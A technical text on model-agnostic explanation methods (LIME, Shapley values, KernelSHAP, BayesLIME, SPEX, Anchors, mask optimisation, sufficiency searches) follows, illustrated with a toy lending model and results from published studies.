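Many analysts leave the width at the software's default, but papers differ on what that default is. *s-LIME* (Gaudel et al., 2022) gives it as 0.75 for tabular data, "with no further explanation". *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) gives it as the square root of 0.75 times the number of features, which is 1.5 for the lending model. In the formula above, a width of 0.75 gives q = 0.17 and a width of 1.5 gives q = 0.64, so residence ranks first with one width and last with the other.

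The same thing happens with real models. On a standard wine dataset, Gaudel et al. found that changing the width could drastically change LIME's explanation of a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), and that a width of 0.1 made every coefficient zero. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* shows that a coefficient can change sign, so a feature that seems to support a prediction at one width seems to count against it at another. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) adds that an unlucky width can make an important feature's coefficient zero, so the explanation omits it.

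According to *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, a wide kernel is the safer choice, so the default is satisfactory. A wide kernel would also work better for the lending model. But a very wide kernel gives all perturbations about the same weight, which makes the explanation hardly local. In experiments, *OptiLIME* (2020) found that wider kernels gave more stable explanations but the surrogate fitted the model less closely.

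### Shapley values

Shapley values avoid the kernel width by averaging over every order in which the features could arrive. They come from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on dividing the proceeds of a game among its players. Here the players are features and the proceeds are the score. Write v(S) for the score when the applicant keeps only the features in the set S. With d features, the value of feature i is

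φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × (v(S with i added) − v(S))

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in it. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Income can come first (a third of the orders), after residence alone (a sixth), after marriage alone (a sixth) or after both (a third). It adds 0.7 in the first two cases and nothing in the others, so its value is 0.7 × (1/3 + 1/6) = 0.35. Marriage gets 0.35 by the same calculation, and residence gets 0.2 because it adds 0.2 in every order. Integrated gradients gave the same result, (0.35, 0.35, 0.2), with an all-zero baseline, but this calculation needs no gradients.

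The Shapley value also works on the bank's decision, where gradients fail. If v is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5, 0), so residence correctly gets nothing. LIME also does better here. Its coefficients are q/(1 + q) for income and marriage and 0 for residence, so no kernel width can put residence first. Occlusion gives (0, 0, 0), since this applicant would still get the loan if any single feature were removed. An analyst who cares about decisions should probably explain them directly, and any model-agnostic method allows that.

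Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, base their argument for Shapley values on three properties. The attributions plus a constant should add up to the model's output, an absent feature should get zero, and a feature's attribution should not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before in every case. They prove that only Shapley values have all three properties among additive attributions. LIME's attributions generally do not have all three. At q = 1, for example, its coefficients for the lending model equal the Shapley values, but its constant is 0.175, so the surrogate predicts 1.075 for an applicant whose score is 0.9.

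The proof takes v as given, and the analyst determines v by choosing replacement values. If the analyst averages over the 100 past applicants instead of using zeros, residence ranks first again, as it did with TreeSHAP.

### KernelSHAP and the number of subsets

Lundberg and Lee also showed that a regression like LIME's produces Shapley values if it has no complexity penalty and uses a particular weight for each subset:

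π(S) = (d − 1) / (C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|))

C(d, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. They called the method Kernel SHAP. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty set and the full set, which forces the surrogate to match the scores of those two sets exactly. In practice, a program can use a large constant such as one million instead, according to *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package.

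This kernel weights subsets very differently from LIME's. With seven features, a subset of one or six features has a weight of 1/7, and a subset of three or four has a weight of 1/70. An application with only one feature left therefore counts as much as one with only one feature missing, whereas LIME would treat the first as far from the original. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) describes KernelSHAP as a linear approximation to the model with its own definition of the neighbourhood. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that replacing LIME's usual kernel with the Shapley one significantly changed how credit for non-linear effects was distributed.

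An exact answer requires the score for every subset of features. Seven features have only 2⁷ = 128 subsets, but averaging each score over 100 past applicants already takes 12,800 runs of the model. With 100 features, there are about 10³⁰ subsets. KernelSHAP therefore draws a random sample of subsets, choosing those with high weight more often, and fits the regression to the sample.

The original method came with no guidance on how many subsets to draw. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) compared the original with a new version that is correct on average, using each to explain one prediction from census data 250 times. Almost all the error in both versions came from random variation between runs, and the original varied less, so they recommend keeping it. They also propose pairing each subset with its opposite, so that a program that queries the model with income only also queries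 it with everything except income. This reduced the variation without extra queries. They estimate the remaining error while the program runs, so it can stop once the values are precise enough.

### Repeated runs and BayesLIME

LIME has the same problem with sampling. *S-LIME* (2021) demonstrates this on breast-cancer data. The researchers trained a random forest of 500 trees, picked one test case, and ran LIME on it 100 times, with 1,000 perturbations and five selected features each time. Only three features appeared consistently, and even their order varied. A doctor who ran LIME once would have seen five features and could not have told which two were there by chance.

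In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) responded with BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which attach a credible interval to every attribution. Both methods treat the surrogate's coefficients as uncertain and estimate them by Bayesian regression on the perturbations so far. Each interval is a range that should contain the coefficient with a stated probability, such as 95%. The central estimate is the one LIME or KernelSHAP would give with the same weights.

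One example uses COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 defendants that records whether police rearrested them within two years. LIME gave contradictory explanations of the same prediction when run with 100 and with 2,000 perturbations. With 100, BayesLIME's intervals overlapped, so the ranking of features was uncertain. With 2,000, the intervals were narrow enough to show that being female was the most important feature.

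The intervals also indicate how much more work is needed. After S initial perturbations, the estimated number of further ones is

G = 4s² / (π̄ × (W/k)²) − S

where s² is the surrogate's average squared error, π̄ is the average weight of a perturbation, W is the desired width of the interval, and k is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If s² is 0.03 and all weights are 1, a width of 0.1 takes about 46 perturbations in total and a width of 0.01 takes about 4,600. On images of the handwritten digit 4, the estimate ranged from 200 to 20,000 at the stricter levels of certainty, so a fixed number for all inputs wastes queries on some and leaves others unreliable.

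Slack and colleagues can also reduce the number of queries by choosing perturbations whose outputs the surrogate predicts with the least certainty. On photographs of French bulldogs, the explanation converged within a couple of hundred queries, compared with over 1,000 for random sampling. Their methods' explanations were on average 53% more stable across slightly different inputs than those of the original methods, although BayesSHAP brought no significant improvement on a credit dataset.

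In tests, 95% intervals from 100 perturbations contained the value computed from 10,000 perturbations 91% to 97% of the time for BayesLIME and 88% to 98% of the time for BayesSHAP. These rates are good, but the reference value came from the same method with the same kernel, so the test measures only sampling error. With enough perturbations, BayesLIME's interval for income in the lending model would narrow around 0.117 at q = 0.2 and around 0.311 at q = 0.8, while residence would be at 0.2 in both cases. The two explanations would therefore rank the features in opposite orders, even though each would look certain.

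### Explaining language models by querying them

To explain a language model that is accessible only through an interface, the analyst masks different parts of the prompt and records a number each time. For a classifier, this number can be the score of one class. For generated text, *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability the model assigns to its original answer when given the masked prompt.

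The number of queries grows quickly. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) used KernelSHAP to measure how 100 adjectives affected the answers of five language models. It sampled 200 subsets for each of 285 questions, which took 57,000 calls per model, and follow-up experiments brought the total to about 1.4 million. This was enough to identify the adjectives with large effects across many questions, but 200 samples probably would not give a reliable explanation for any single question. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that sampled Shapley explanations of text classifiers became stable only above 2,000 samples. It instead trains another model to predict the Shapley values directly, which requires fewer queries, but that model can also be wrong.

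A separate score for each word may also be the wrong form of explanation. Kang and colleagues give the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words individually give "never" and "fails" positive scores, although each word is negative alone and only their combination is positive. Their method, SPEX, looks for such interactions.

It does so by writing the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each subset of features. Each term changes sign whenever the analyst masks or restores a feature in its subset. This is a Fourier transform for yes-or-no inputs. Five of the lending model's eight possible terms are non-zero: a constant, one for each feature, and one for income and marriage together. The pair's term is as large as the term for income alone, at 0.175, which shows that the two features interact.

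A long prompt has an enormous number of possible terms, but Kang and colleagues observe that a few usually account for most of the output. SPEX chooses its masks using an error-correcting code, a tool for recovering messages from noisy signals, and decodes the model's outputs to find the large terms. The number of queries grows with the logarithm of the number of features. SPEX needs about 20,000 queries to find interactions of up to five features among 100 features and, by the same formula, about 30,000 among 1,000.

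Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of queries roughly tenfold. They noticed that large interactions tend to come with smaller ones inside them, as the income-marriage term comes with terms for income and for marriage. Decision trees learn this pattern well, so ProxySPEX fits a set of trees to the language model's answers and extracts the interactions from them. The tests used between two and eight times n × log₂(n) queries for n features, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for n = 100. A large interaction without smaller ones inside it would be harder to find, but over 80% of the expected smaller interactions were present in the two tasks that Butler and colleagues examined.

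Both studies measure faithfulness by how well the surrogate predicts the model's output on random masks. ProxySPEX did about 15% to 25% better than the lasso, which scores features individually. The measure is less fair to Shapley values, which Butler and colleagues say score below zero, worse than always guessing the average. On the lending model's eight scores, the Shapley surrogate gets 0.40 out of 1 and LIME's surrogate at q = 1 gets 0.70, yet their attributions are identical. The surrogates differ only in their constants, which a reader of the explanation would normally ignore.

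SPEX has also done well on a question-answering dataset where people had marked the sentences necessary for each answer. This is closer to a test of plausibility, because a model might reach the answer from other sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that a flat list of marked text poorly matches an explanation made of combinations. It describes SPEX as highly transferable in principle but notes that the method has been tested on only a handful of datasets.

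### Choosing between the two families

| | Model-specific methods | Model-agnostic methods |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Gradients, activations or tree structure | Inputs and outputs only |
| Cost of one explanation | Often one forward and one backward pass; up to a few hundred for integrated gradients | One run per feature for occlusion; hundreds to tens of thousands for the sampling methods |
| Exactness | No sampling error for gradients or TreeSHAP; integrated gradients approximates an integral | Exact if the analyst can query every subset, otherwise subject to sampling error |
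| Comparability across models | Poor when the method or its rules must change with the architecture | Good if features, replacement values and settings stay the same |
| Typical failure | Saturated gradients, or credit that depends on how someone wrote the network | Too few samples, an arbitrary kernel width, or perturbed inputs unlike any real case |

Model-specific methods are better for developers who have the model and want to know where in it something goes wrong, and for anyone with long inputs. For a typical long tool-use task in the study by Tan and colleagues, even the smallest ProxySPEX budget would be about 336,000 queries. Treating whole sentences or documents as single features would reduce that number, but the explanation would be less detailed.

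Model-agnostic methods suit outsiders, and also insiders who need to compare different kinds of model. If the bank replaces its neural network with trees that give the same scores, KernelSHAP with zero as the replacement value still attributes 0.35 to marriage. Rewriting the network without changing its scores wouldn't change that number either, though it could change the result of layer-wise relevance propagation. With only a few features, the analyst can also query every combination instead of sampling.

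For decision trees, a model-agnostic method can compute the same values as a model-specific one. KernelSHAP with the 100 past applicants as replacements matches TreeSHAP, but it runs the model 800 times, once for each combination of feature subset and past applicant, while TreeSHAP reads the trees directly. TreeSHAP is therefore the better choice for anyone who has the trees, perhaps with KernelSHAP run on a few cases to check the software. If the two disagree, the cause may be sampling error or a different treatment of absent features, so the analyst needs to check both before concluding that either method is wrong.

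*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, a newer method that combines model-agnostic and model-specific techniques. It queries a black box, fits trees to the outputs, and computes exact values for the trees with a generalised form of TreeSHAP. Since the trees only approximate the model, a second step estimates the difference and corrects for it. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX and a version of KernelSHAP for interactions. One of its explanations of an image-and-text model took 2,048 queries. The correction can make the estimates less accurate when it relies on too few samples, and Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features. With longer inputs the analyst often has to omit the correction, and the exact values then describe the trees, which may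 differ from the model.

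## Selecting an explanation by repeated perturbation

LIME and KernelSHAP query a model on many perturbations and then fit one surrogate to all the results. Other methods search. They try one candidate explanation after another, score each by how the model responds, and report the best one they find. The search is a loop:

1. Propose a candidate, such as a set of features to keep.
2. Make perturbations that fit the candidate, with replacement values for the other features.
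3. Submit the perturbations to the model.
4. Turn the outputs into a score.
5. Keep the candidate if it beats the best so far, and otherwise discard it.
6. Stop if the best candidate is good enough or the budget of queries has run out. Otherwise return to step 1.

As with Shapley values, there are usually too many subsets to check every one. The lending model has only eight, so we can see what a perfect search would return.

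### The Anchors algorithm

A LIME explanation doesn't specify which other inputs it applies to. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives the example of a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. In "This movie is not bad", the word "not" counts towards a positive prediction, but a reader who expects the same of "not good" will be wrong. The corresponding anchor is the rule that a sentence with both "not" and "bad" gets a positive prediction, and the rule doesn't apply to other sentences.

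Two numbers describe a rule A:

precision(A) = the share of perturbations satisfying A that keep the original prediction

coverage(A) = the share of all perturbations that satisfy A

Ribeiro and colleagues require a precision of at least 0.95. Among the rules that meet this threshold, they look for the one with the highest coverage, because it applies to the most cases.

The search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition per round. To estimate a rule's precision, the program fixes the features in the rule, varies the others, and counts how often the prediction stays the same. Testing every rule on a small, fixed number of perturbations would be unreliable. Suppose 30 rules all have a true precision of 0.9, and the program tests each on a separate set of 20 perturbations. Any one rule has a 12% chance of a perfect result, but the chance that at least one of the 30 gets a perfect result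 is 98%.

Ribeiro and colleagues use KL-LUCB, an algorithm for "multi-armed bandit" problems. The name refers to a gambler who wants to find the best-paying slot machine with as few coins as possible. Here each rule is a machine, each query is a play, and a play wins if the prediction stays the same. KL-LUCB maintains a lower and an upper bound on every rule's precision. At each step it picks the rule with the highest average precision so far and, from the rest, the rule with the highest upper bound, and tests each on one more perturbation. It stops when the second rule's upper bound is no more than a small tolerance above the first rule's lower bound. Most queries therefore test rules that could still be the best.

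The leading rule's precision may still be below 0.95. If the threshold falls between the bounds on its precision, the program keeps sampling until both bounds are on the same side. Even a perfect rule needs a fair number of queries to pass. A rule with a precision of exactly 0.95 has about a 5% chance of keeping the prediction 59 times in a row, so a shorter run of successes would be weak evidence that a rule's precision is above 0.95.

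Extending only the best rule in each round could produce a poor final rule, because a condition that looks good alone may combine badly with others. The full algorithm therefore uses beam search, which carries several rules forward (ten in the published experiments). When a rule passes the threshold, the program saves it if it has higher coverage than the rule already saved. It also drops every candidate whose coverage is no higher than the saved rule's, since adding conditions cannot raise coverage. The search ends when no candidates are left, which always happens eventually because a rule that fixes every feature has a precision of 1.

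### A tie between two rules

For the applicant with a steady income, a spouse and long residence, we can calculate precision and coverage exactly. If the program draws the free features evenly from 0 and 1, the results are:

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.75 | 1 |
| Steady income | 1 | 0.5 |
| Married | 1 | 0.5 |
| Long residence | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Steady income and married | 1 | 0.25 |

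The search ends after one round because "steady income" and "married" both pass and every longer rule has lower coverage. The two rules have equal coverage. In Ribeiro and colleagues' outline, a new rule replaces the saved one only if its coverage is strictly higher, so the program keeps whichever of the two it examines first. If income comes before marriage in the bank's data, the explanation is "steady income, therefore approve", and the flaw in the model stays hidden. Swapping the two columns would expose it. If the program estimates coverage from random samples, the choice between the two rules depends on chance.

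A different source of perturbations can break the tie, though for a reason unrelated to the model. For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues take the free features from real records. Of the bank's 100 past applicants, 60 had a steady income and 30 were married without a steady income. Suppose 20 of the 60 were also married. Steady income is then more common than marriage among the applicants, so "steady income" has higher coverage (0.6 versus 0.5) and the search returns it.

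These records also raise the precision of "long residence" to 0.9, because the bank would approve 90 of the 100 applicants anyway. At a bank that approved 96 in 100, long residence would count as an anchor without affecting any decision. A reader therefore needs to know how often the model gives the same answer when no rule applies.

*Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) reports that the default program for text looks for the shortest rule instead of calculating coverage, which can take a lot of computing time. The program also replaces words with a placeholder, whereas the 2018 paper replaced them with similar words. When several rules qualify, which can happen if the model is confident, the program picks one at random. However, Lopardo and colleagues prove that when an idealised version of the method is applied to linear text classifiers, the rule contains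 only words that count towards the prediction, starting with the most influential.

### What people learned from anchors

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors by forward simulation on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. One model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, another predicted whether a released prisoner would be rearrested, and a third answered questions about two images. Participants predicted each model's output on new cases before and after seeing explanations, and could say "I don't know" if they were not very confident. The table gives the results with no explanation, one LIME explanation and one anchor, in that order.

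| Task | Answers that were correct | Cases answered | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8%, 68.3%, 100% | 79.6%, 89.2%, 43.1% | 29.8, 28.5, 13.0 |
| Rearrest | 83.1%, 98.1%, 97.8% | 63.5%, 55.4%, 24.6% | 35.7, 24.6, 14.4 |
| First image | 61.5%, 57.5%, 93.0% | 39.8%, 71.5%, 31.9% | 18.7, 8.6, 5.4 |
| Second image | 68.4%, 76.3%, 98.9% | 30.8%, 54.2%, 27.3% | 13.9, 11.1, 3.7 |

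With anchors, people were faster and seldom wrong, but they answered far fewer cases. Multiplying the first two columns suggests that LIME users gave more correct answers in total on every task. On the income task, LIME users were right on about 61% of all cases and wrong on 28%, while anchor users were right on 43% and wrong on none. Anchors are the better choice if a mistake is worse than an "I don't know".

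A second explanation had mixed effects. It reduced LIME users' precision from 98.1% to 72.9% on rearrest and anchor users' precision from 100% to 87.4% on income. Of the 26 participants, 21 preferred anchors and 24 expected to be more precise with them. The other two expected the opposite but were also more precise with anchors.

The study measured whether people could apply a rule, not whether they could notice a flaw. A loan officer who applied the rule "steady income, therefore approve" and answered "I don't know" about every other applicant would score 100% for precision without learning anything about marriage.

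### Faster searches and more realistic perturbations

Anchors can be slow, especially for large models. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) speeds it up by storing unfinished rules. To explain a new input, the program finds a similar input it has already explained and retrieves the rule it stored for that input when the rule's precision reached 0.8. It replaces each feature in this rule with the most similar feature of the new input, then adds conditions until the precision reaches 0.95.

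For sentiment predictions by Llama 3, an open language model with eight billion parameters, the average time per explanation fell from 513 to 59 seconds. The rules were slightly worse, with their average length rising from 4.34 to 5.39 conditions and their coverage falling from 0.10 to 0.09. The speedup was smaller for models that were quick to query, about two times or less.

Reusing rules can also make an explanation depend on which inputs came earlier. Suppose the bank first explains the approval of someone with a steady income but no spouse, and the program stores "steady income". If it carries that condition over to the applicant who has both features, the search can no longer return a rule about marriage alone. The explanation specification should then include the order in which the bank explains its applicants, along with the seeds and settings.

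Other researchers have tried to make the perturbations more realistic. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues kept the patches named in the rule and covered the rest with a different picture, so a dog's face could appear in the middle of the sea. David, Keane and Noh (2019), in *GANchors*, doubted that explanations based on such images should be trusted. They filled the gaps with a generative adversarial network, a model trained to produce images like those in a dataset. On handwritten digits, the average explanation took 35 minutes instead of five seconds. Several improvements reduced this to 1.6 minutes, about 20 times as long as the original method took.

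### Mask optimisation

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for the part of an image that a classifier needs. They give each pixel i a mask value mᵢ between 1, which keeps the pixel, and 0, which deletes it. In the "deletion game", the search minimises

λ × Σ(1 − mᵢ) + f(x after applying the mask)

The first term penalizes each deletion with weight λ, and the second is the score of the class under study. A good mask therefore greatly lowers the score while deleting little. In the "preservation game", the goal is instead to find the smallest region that keeps the score high.

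Since mask values can vary continuously, the program can improve the mask by gradient descent. The published experiments used 300 small steps. The method needs gradients, so it is model-specific by the definition used here, although Fong and Vedaldi call it model-agnostic because it doesn't depend on a particular architecture.

Gradient descent can run into the saturation problem again. Suppose λ is 0.3 in the lending model, with zeros as replacement values. Deleting nothing gives a total of 0.9. Deleting income and marriage gives the lowest possible total, 0.8, which consists of a penalty of 0.6 and a remaining score of 0.2. A search that starts from the complete application never finds this solution, because deleting a little of either income or marriage adds to the penalty without lowering the score while the other is intact. A search that starts with everything deleted does find it. Restoring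 residence reduces the penalty by 0.3 and adds only 0.2 to the score, while restoring income or marriage would add 0.7 to the score. Fong and Vedaldi start from a mask that already suppresses 99% of the score, which avoids at least this problem.

The search can also find deletions that lower the network's score without removing the object. In one image, the mask formed swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it left a pole in place and produced sharp marks in the sky. Both counted as good explanations under the formula. Fong and Vedaldi made such deletions harder to find by using a coarse mask of 28 × 28 cells, penalising jagged patterns, and shifting the image slightly at random. They also preferred blurring regions to replacing them with a constant colour or random noise, because blurring creates fewer sharp edges.

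They then tested simplified versions of the masks on 5,000 images with all three kinds of replacement, two of which the search had not used. The scores fell quickly with each kind. This is better evidence than a low score under blurring alone, because a mask that exploits a quirk of blurred images would probably fail with the other two.

Masks sometimes selected parts of an image that people would not expect. For "chocolate sauce", the mask selected a spoon instead of the jar of sauce, and manually covering each one confirmed that the spoon mattered more to the prediction. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that the training images contained more spoons than jars, which seemed true of the images they inspected.

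### Sufficient input subsets

Anchors and mask optimisation usually return one explanation, which is a problem when several are equally good. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) instead collects several sufficient input subsets. Each subset contains enough features to preserve the model's decision when all other features are set to replacement values, and removing any feature from the subset would lose that decision.

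The method starts with all the features and repeatedly removes the one whose removal lowers the score least, until none are left. Then it restores features in reverse order until the score reaches the decision threshold. The restored features form the first subset. The method removes that subset from the input and repeats the process on the remaining features until they can no longer support the decision. Removing all the features one by one from a 100-word input takes 5,050 queries, because the method tests 100 removals, then 99, and so on.

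For the lending model, let the replacement value be zero and the threshold 0.5. As with occlusion, removing income or marriage alone does not lower the score, so the two tie. Suppose the program removes income first, then residence, which leaves a score of 0.7, and finally marriage. Restoring marriage alone gives 0.7, so "married" is the first subset. The second pass starts with income and residence and finds "steady income". Residence alone scores only 0.2, so the search stops. The bank now has both rules and can see the flaw. A different tie-break would only change the order in which the rules are found.

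The bank would get no explanation if it replaced each feature with its average value, as Carter and colleagues recommend. For the 100 past applicants, 20 of whom were married and had a steady income, the averages are 0.6 for income, 0.5 for marriage and 0.5 for residence. An applicant with these values scores 0.8 and gets the loan. Since the decision stays the same when every feature is replaced, no feature seems necessary to it, and the method returns nothing. Carter and colleagues intend this because they want to explain unusual decisions, which for this bank are refusals, rather than default ones.

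The subsets also cannot overlap. If a bank required a steady income plus either marriage or long residence, the first subset would contain income and one of the other two features. The remaining feature would not be enough on its own, so the search would stop. A tie-break would again decide whether marriage appeared.

Carter and colleagues tested the method on a network that predicts how beer reviewers rate aroma. When other methods, including LIME and integrated gradients, selected the same number of words, their selections often failed to preserve the prediction. The sentences that people had marked as being about aroma in some reviews often failed to preserve it too, so the network must have used other parts of the text.

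### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

A search can also rank sets of features directly by how much the output falls:

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only the selected features kept)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x with the selected features removed)

Low sufficiency is good, because the selected features alone preserve most of the score. High comprehensiveness is good, because the model loses a lot without them. With zeros as replacement values, the lending model gives:

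| Selected features | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.2 | 0 |
| Marriage | 0.2 | 0 |
| Residence | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Income and marriage | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Income and residence | 0 | 0.2 |
| Marriage and residence | 0 | 0.2 |

If the explanation is limited to one feature, the best choice by sufficiency is income or marriage, because either one alone scores 0.7. The best choice by comprehensiveness is residence, because for a single feature comprehensiveness is the same calculation as occlusion. With two features, the best pair by comprehensiveness is income and marriage, which decide the loan, and the best pair by sufficiency is residence with either income or marriage. These scores are exact, so a better search would not make the two measures agree.

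### Comparing search with LIME

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared search methods with LIME, integrated gradients and Anchors in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They used six text-classification datasets, including SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. For each dataset, they trained ten BERT models in the usual way and ten with an extra step described below. They then explained predictions on 500 test inputs. They averaged sufficiency over explanations that kept 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, and comprehensiveness over explanations that removed the same shares.

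Their best method, parallel local search, runs ten searches at once. Each starts from a random set of words of the permitted size, swaps a word in the set for one outside it, and keeps the swap only if the score improves. The searches share a record of the sets they have tried, so they never query the same set twice. Random search, a simple baseline, draws sets at random and keeps the one with the best score.

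Each method could use about 1,000 passes through the model per explanation. On the five datasets in the main comparison, random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten cases, by up to 21.5 points (hundredths of a probability), though one of the nine margins was a negligible 0.07 points. LIME beat random search on comprehensiveness in seven of ten cases. Parallel local search had the best sufficiency in all ten cases and the best comprehensiveness in nine, and was the only method that consistently beat random search. On the sixth dataset, where sentences were short enough to try every set of words, parallel local search came within 0.01 points of the best possible average.

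Two differences help explain why LIME lost to random search. Random search scores every set it draws by the measure used to compare the methods, whereas LIME uses 996 passes to fit its surrogate, picks one set of each size from the surrogate's ranking, and only then scores those sets. The search methods also had 1,000 passes for each of the four sizes, while LIME needed about 1,000 for all four together. When Hase and colleagues limited the searches to 1,000 passes in total, search methods did better in 15 of 24 comparisons and LIME in eight, seven of them on comprehensiveness. They suggest that LIME may be the best choice when queries are limited, the analyst wants explanations of many sizes, and comprehensiveness is the goal.

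### Replacement values and unfamiliar inputs

Most perturbed inputs, such as a text with 90% of its words missing, are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs the model was trained on. Researchers had long worried that the score might fall because such an input is strange, not because important words are missing. Hase and colleagues answer that the cause of the fall is clear for a single trained model, because replacing the features changed the prediction. They think the real problem is what people learn from the explanation.

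People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. But a model's response to kinds of input missing from that data depends heavily on its random starting values and on design choices. Hase and colleagues imagine a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Removing the word from an input leaves only a mask token, a placeholder that never appeared in the sentiment data. Every explanation then compares the model's score for a word with its score for this placeholder. Hase and colleagues call such explanations socially misaligned, Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information from what people expect.

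This can affect a search. Suppose again that every married applicant in the bank's records also has a steady income. Two networks could then agree on every record, even if one computes the original formula and the other computes 0.7 × a + 0.2 × c and ignores marriage. With the free features drawn evenly from 0 and 1, the rule "married" has a precision of 1 for the first network and 0.5 for the second. The networks differ only on married applicants without a steady income, and the training data contained none, so the starting values may have determined which formula the bank got.

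In this case, though, the unfamiliar input is worth testing, because a married person without a steady income may apply and the bank should know what its model would do. Hase and colleagues' objection is stronger for inputs that will never occur in use, such as a review in which most words are placeholders.

The way words are replaced affects how much accuracy a model loses. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing random words. Hiding words from the model's attention layers and using the mask token reduced accuracy least. Replacing words with vectors of zeros was up to 10.45 points worse than using the mask token. Averaging over plausible words suggested by a language model was regularly more than ten points worse than the best method, even though it should give the most natural text. The comparison may have been unfair, because this method is slow and Hase and colleagues tried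 it on only one random set of removals per input, while the other methods got a majority vote over ten. Plausible words can also change the meaning of a sentence, in which case a wrong answer doesn't show that the text was unlike the model's training data.

Changing the training was the more effective remedy. Hase and colleagues' Counterfactual Training adds to each batch a copy of every text with 50% to 95% of its words removed at random, keeping the correct answer unchanged. Accuracy on perturbed texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between most replacement methods nearly disappeared. Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average.

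The explanation scores mostly got worse, as the results for SNLI illustrate:

| Method | Sufficiency, usual training | Sufficiency, extra step | Comprehensiveness, usual training | Comprehensiveness, extra step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 43.76 | 32.91 | 34.01 | 43.22 |
| Anchors | 11.93 | 30.96 | 55.72 | 48.86 |
| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 | 82.18 | 75.34 |
| Random search | −1.54 | 15.38 | 87.36 | 84.63 |
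| Parallel local search | −1.65 | 14.16 | 87.95 | 86.18 |

With the usual training, random search could find a few words that preserved all of the model's confidence. After the extra step, confidence fell by 15 points even with the best words it found. Hase and colleagues conclude that some of the earlier success came from strange inputs, which make it easy to push a model's confidence up or down. They argue that nobody should prefer the usual training just because its models look easier to explain.

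The remedy produces a different model, so it can't help someone who must explain an existing one, and an outsider can't retrain the bank's model. The extra training texts also had words removed at random, while a search looks for unusual sets of words. Training on the sets that searches find would match the test more closely, but could require up to 1,000 times as many passes through the model.

### What a high score shows

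A set of words with good sufficiency keeps the model's output high under the replacement values used in the search. Anyone with access to the model can check this with one query, but it doesn't show that the model relied on those words alone. Hase and colleagues discuss an example from earlier work, a model that predicts whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. A single 8 is enough for the answer "more 8s", so a search for the smallest sufficient set returns one digit. But the earlier researchers had evidence that their model counted all the 8s and 1s. Hase and colleagues reply that the search correctly found a smallest sufficient set, and that anyone who wants the digits the model used must define "used" and search for that. Their reply is fair, but a reader who sees one highlighted digit will probably still think that the model used no others.

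An explanation can also score well on sufficiency by leaving out evidence against the prediction, so that the reader sees only the evidence for it. Scores in the table are negative when the model is more confident with only the selected words than with the whole text. On a dataset of questions about medical trials, parallel local search scored −20.76, an average gain in confidence of about 21 points.

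A higher score is weak evidence that a method is more faithful than another if only that method optimised the score. Parallel local search maximised the same measures that Hase and colleagues used to rank the methods, much as the learned ranking of Arora and colleagues maximised the measure in its benchmark. The result shows that parallel local search is a good search procedure. Showing that its explanations are also more faithful would require scoring them by a measure it did not optimise. One option is to score them with other replacement values, as in Fong and Vedaldi's test on 5,000 images.

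## Why methods disagree about the same prediction

The applicant with a steady income, a spouse and long residence has a score of 0.9, and the explanation methods account for that one number in several ways:

| Method | Income | Marriage | Residence | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | The effect of a very small change in one feature |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | The fall in the score when one feature alone is missing |
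| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.2 | Each feature's part in the rise as all three grow together from zero |
| Shapley values, zeros as replacements | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.2 | The average gain from adding the feature, over all orders |
| Shapley values, past applicants as replacements | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.1 | The same average, compared with past applicants |
| LIME, kernel width 0.66 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.2 | The best linear fit when few features are missing |
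| LIME, kernel width 1.67 | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.2 | The best linear fit when many features may be missing |
| Anchors | Enough alone | Enough alone | Not enough | Whether the feature secures approval whatever the others are |

All of these rows are correct. The zeros for income come from changing income alone, while the values of 0.35 come from building up an application from empty. The anchors row explains the decision, and the other rows explain the score.

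So "income did not matter" and "income mattered as much as anything" can both come from correct calculations. They don't conflict when stated in full. Losing the income alone would have left this applicant's score unchanged, but it would have lowered the score of an applicant without a spouse by 0.7.

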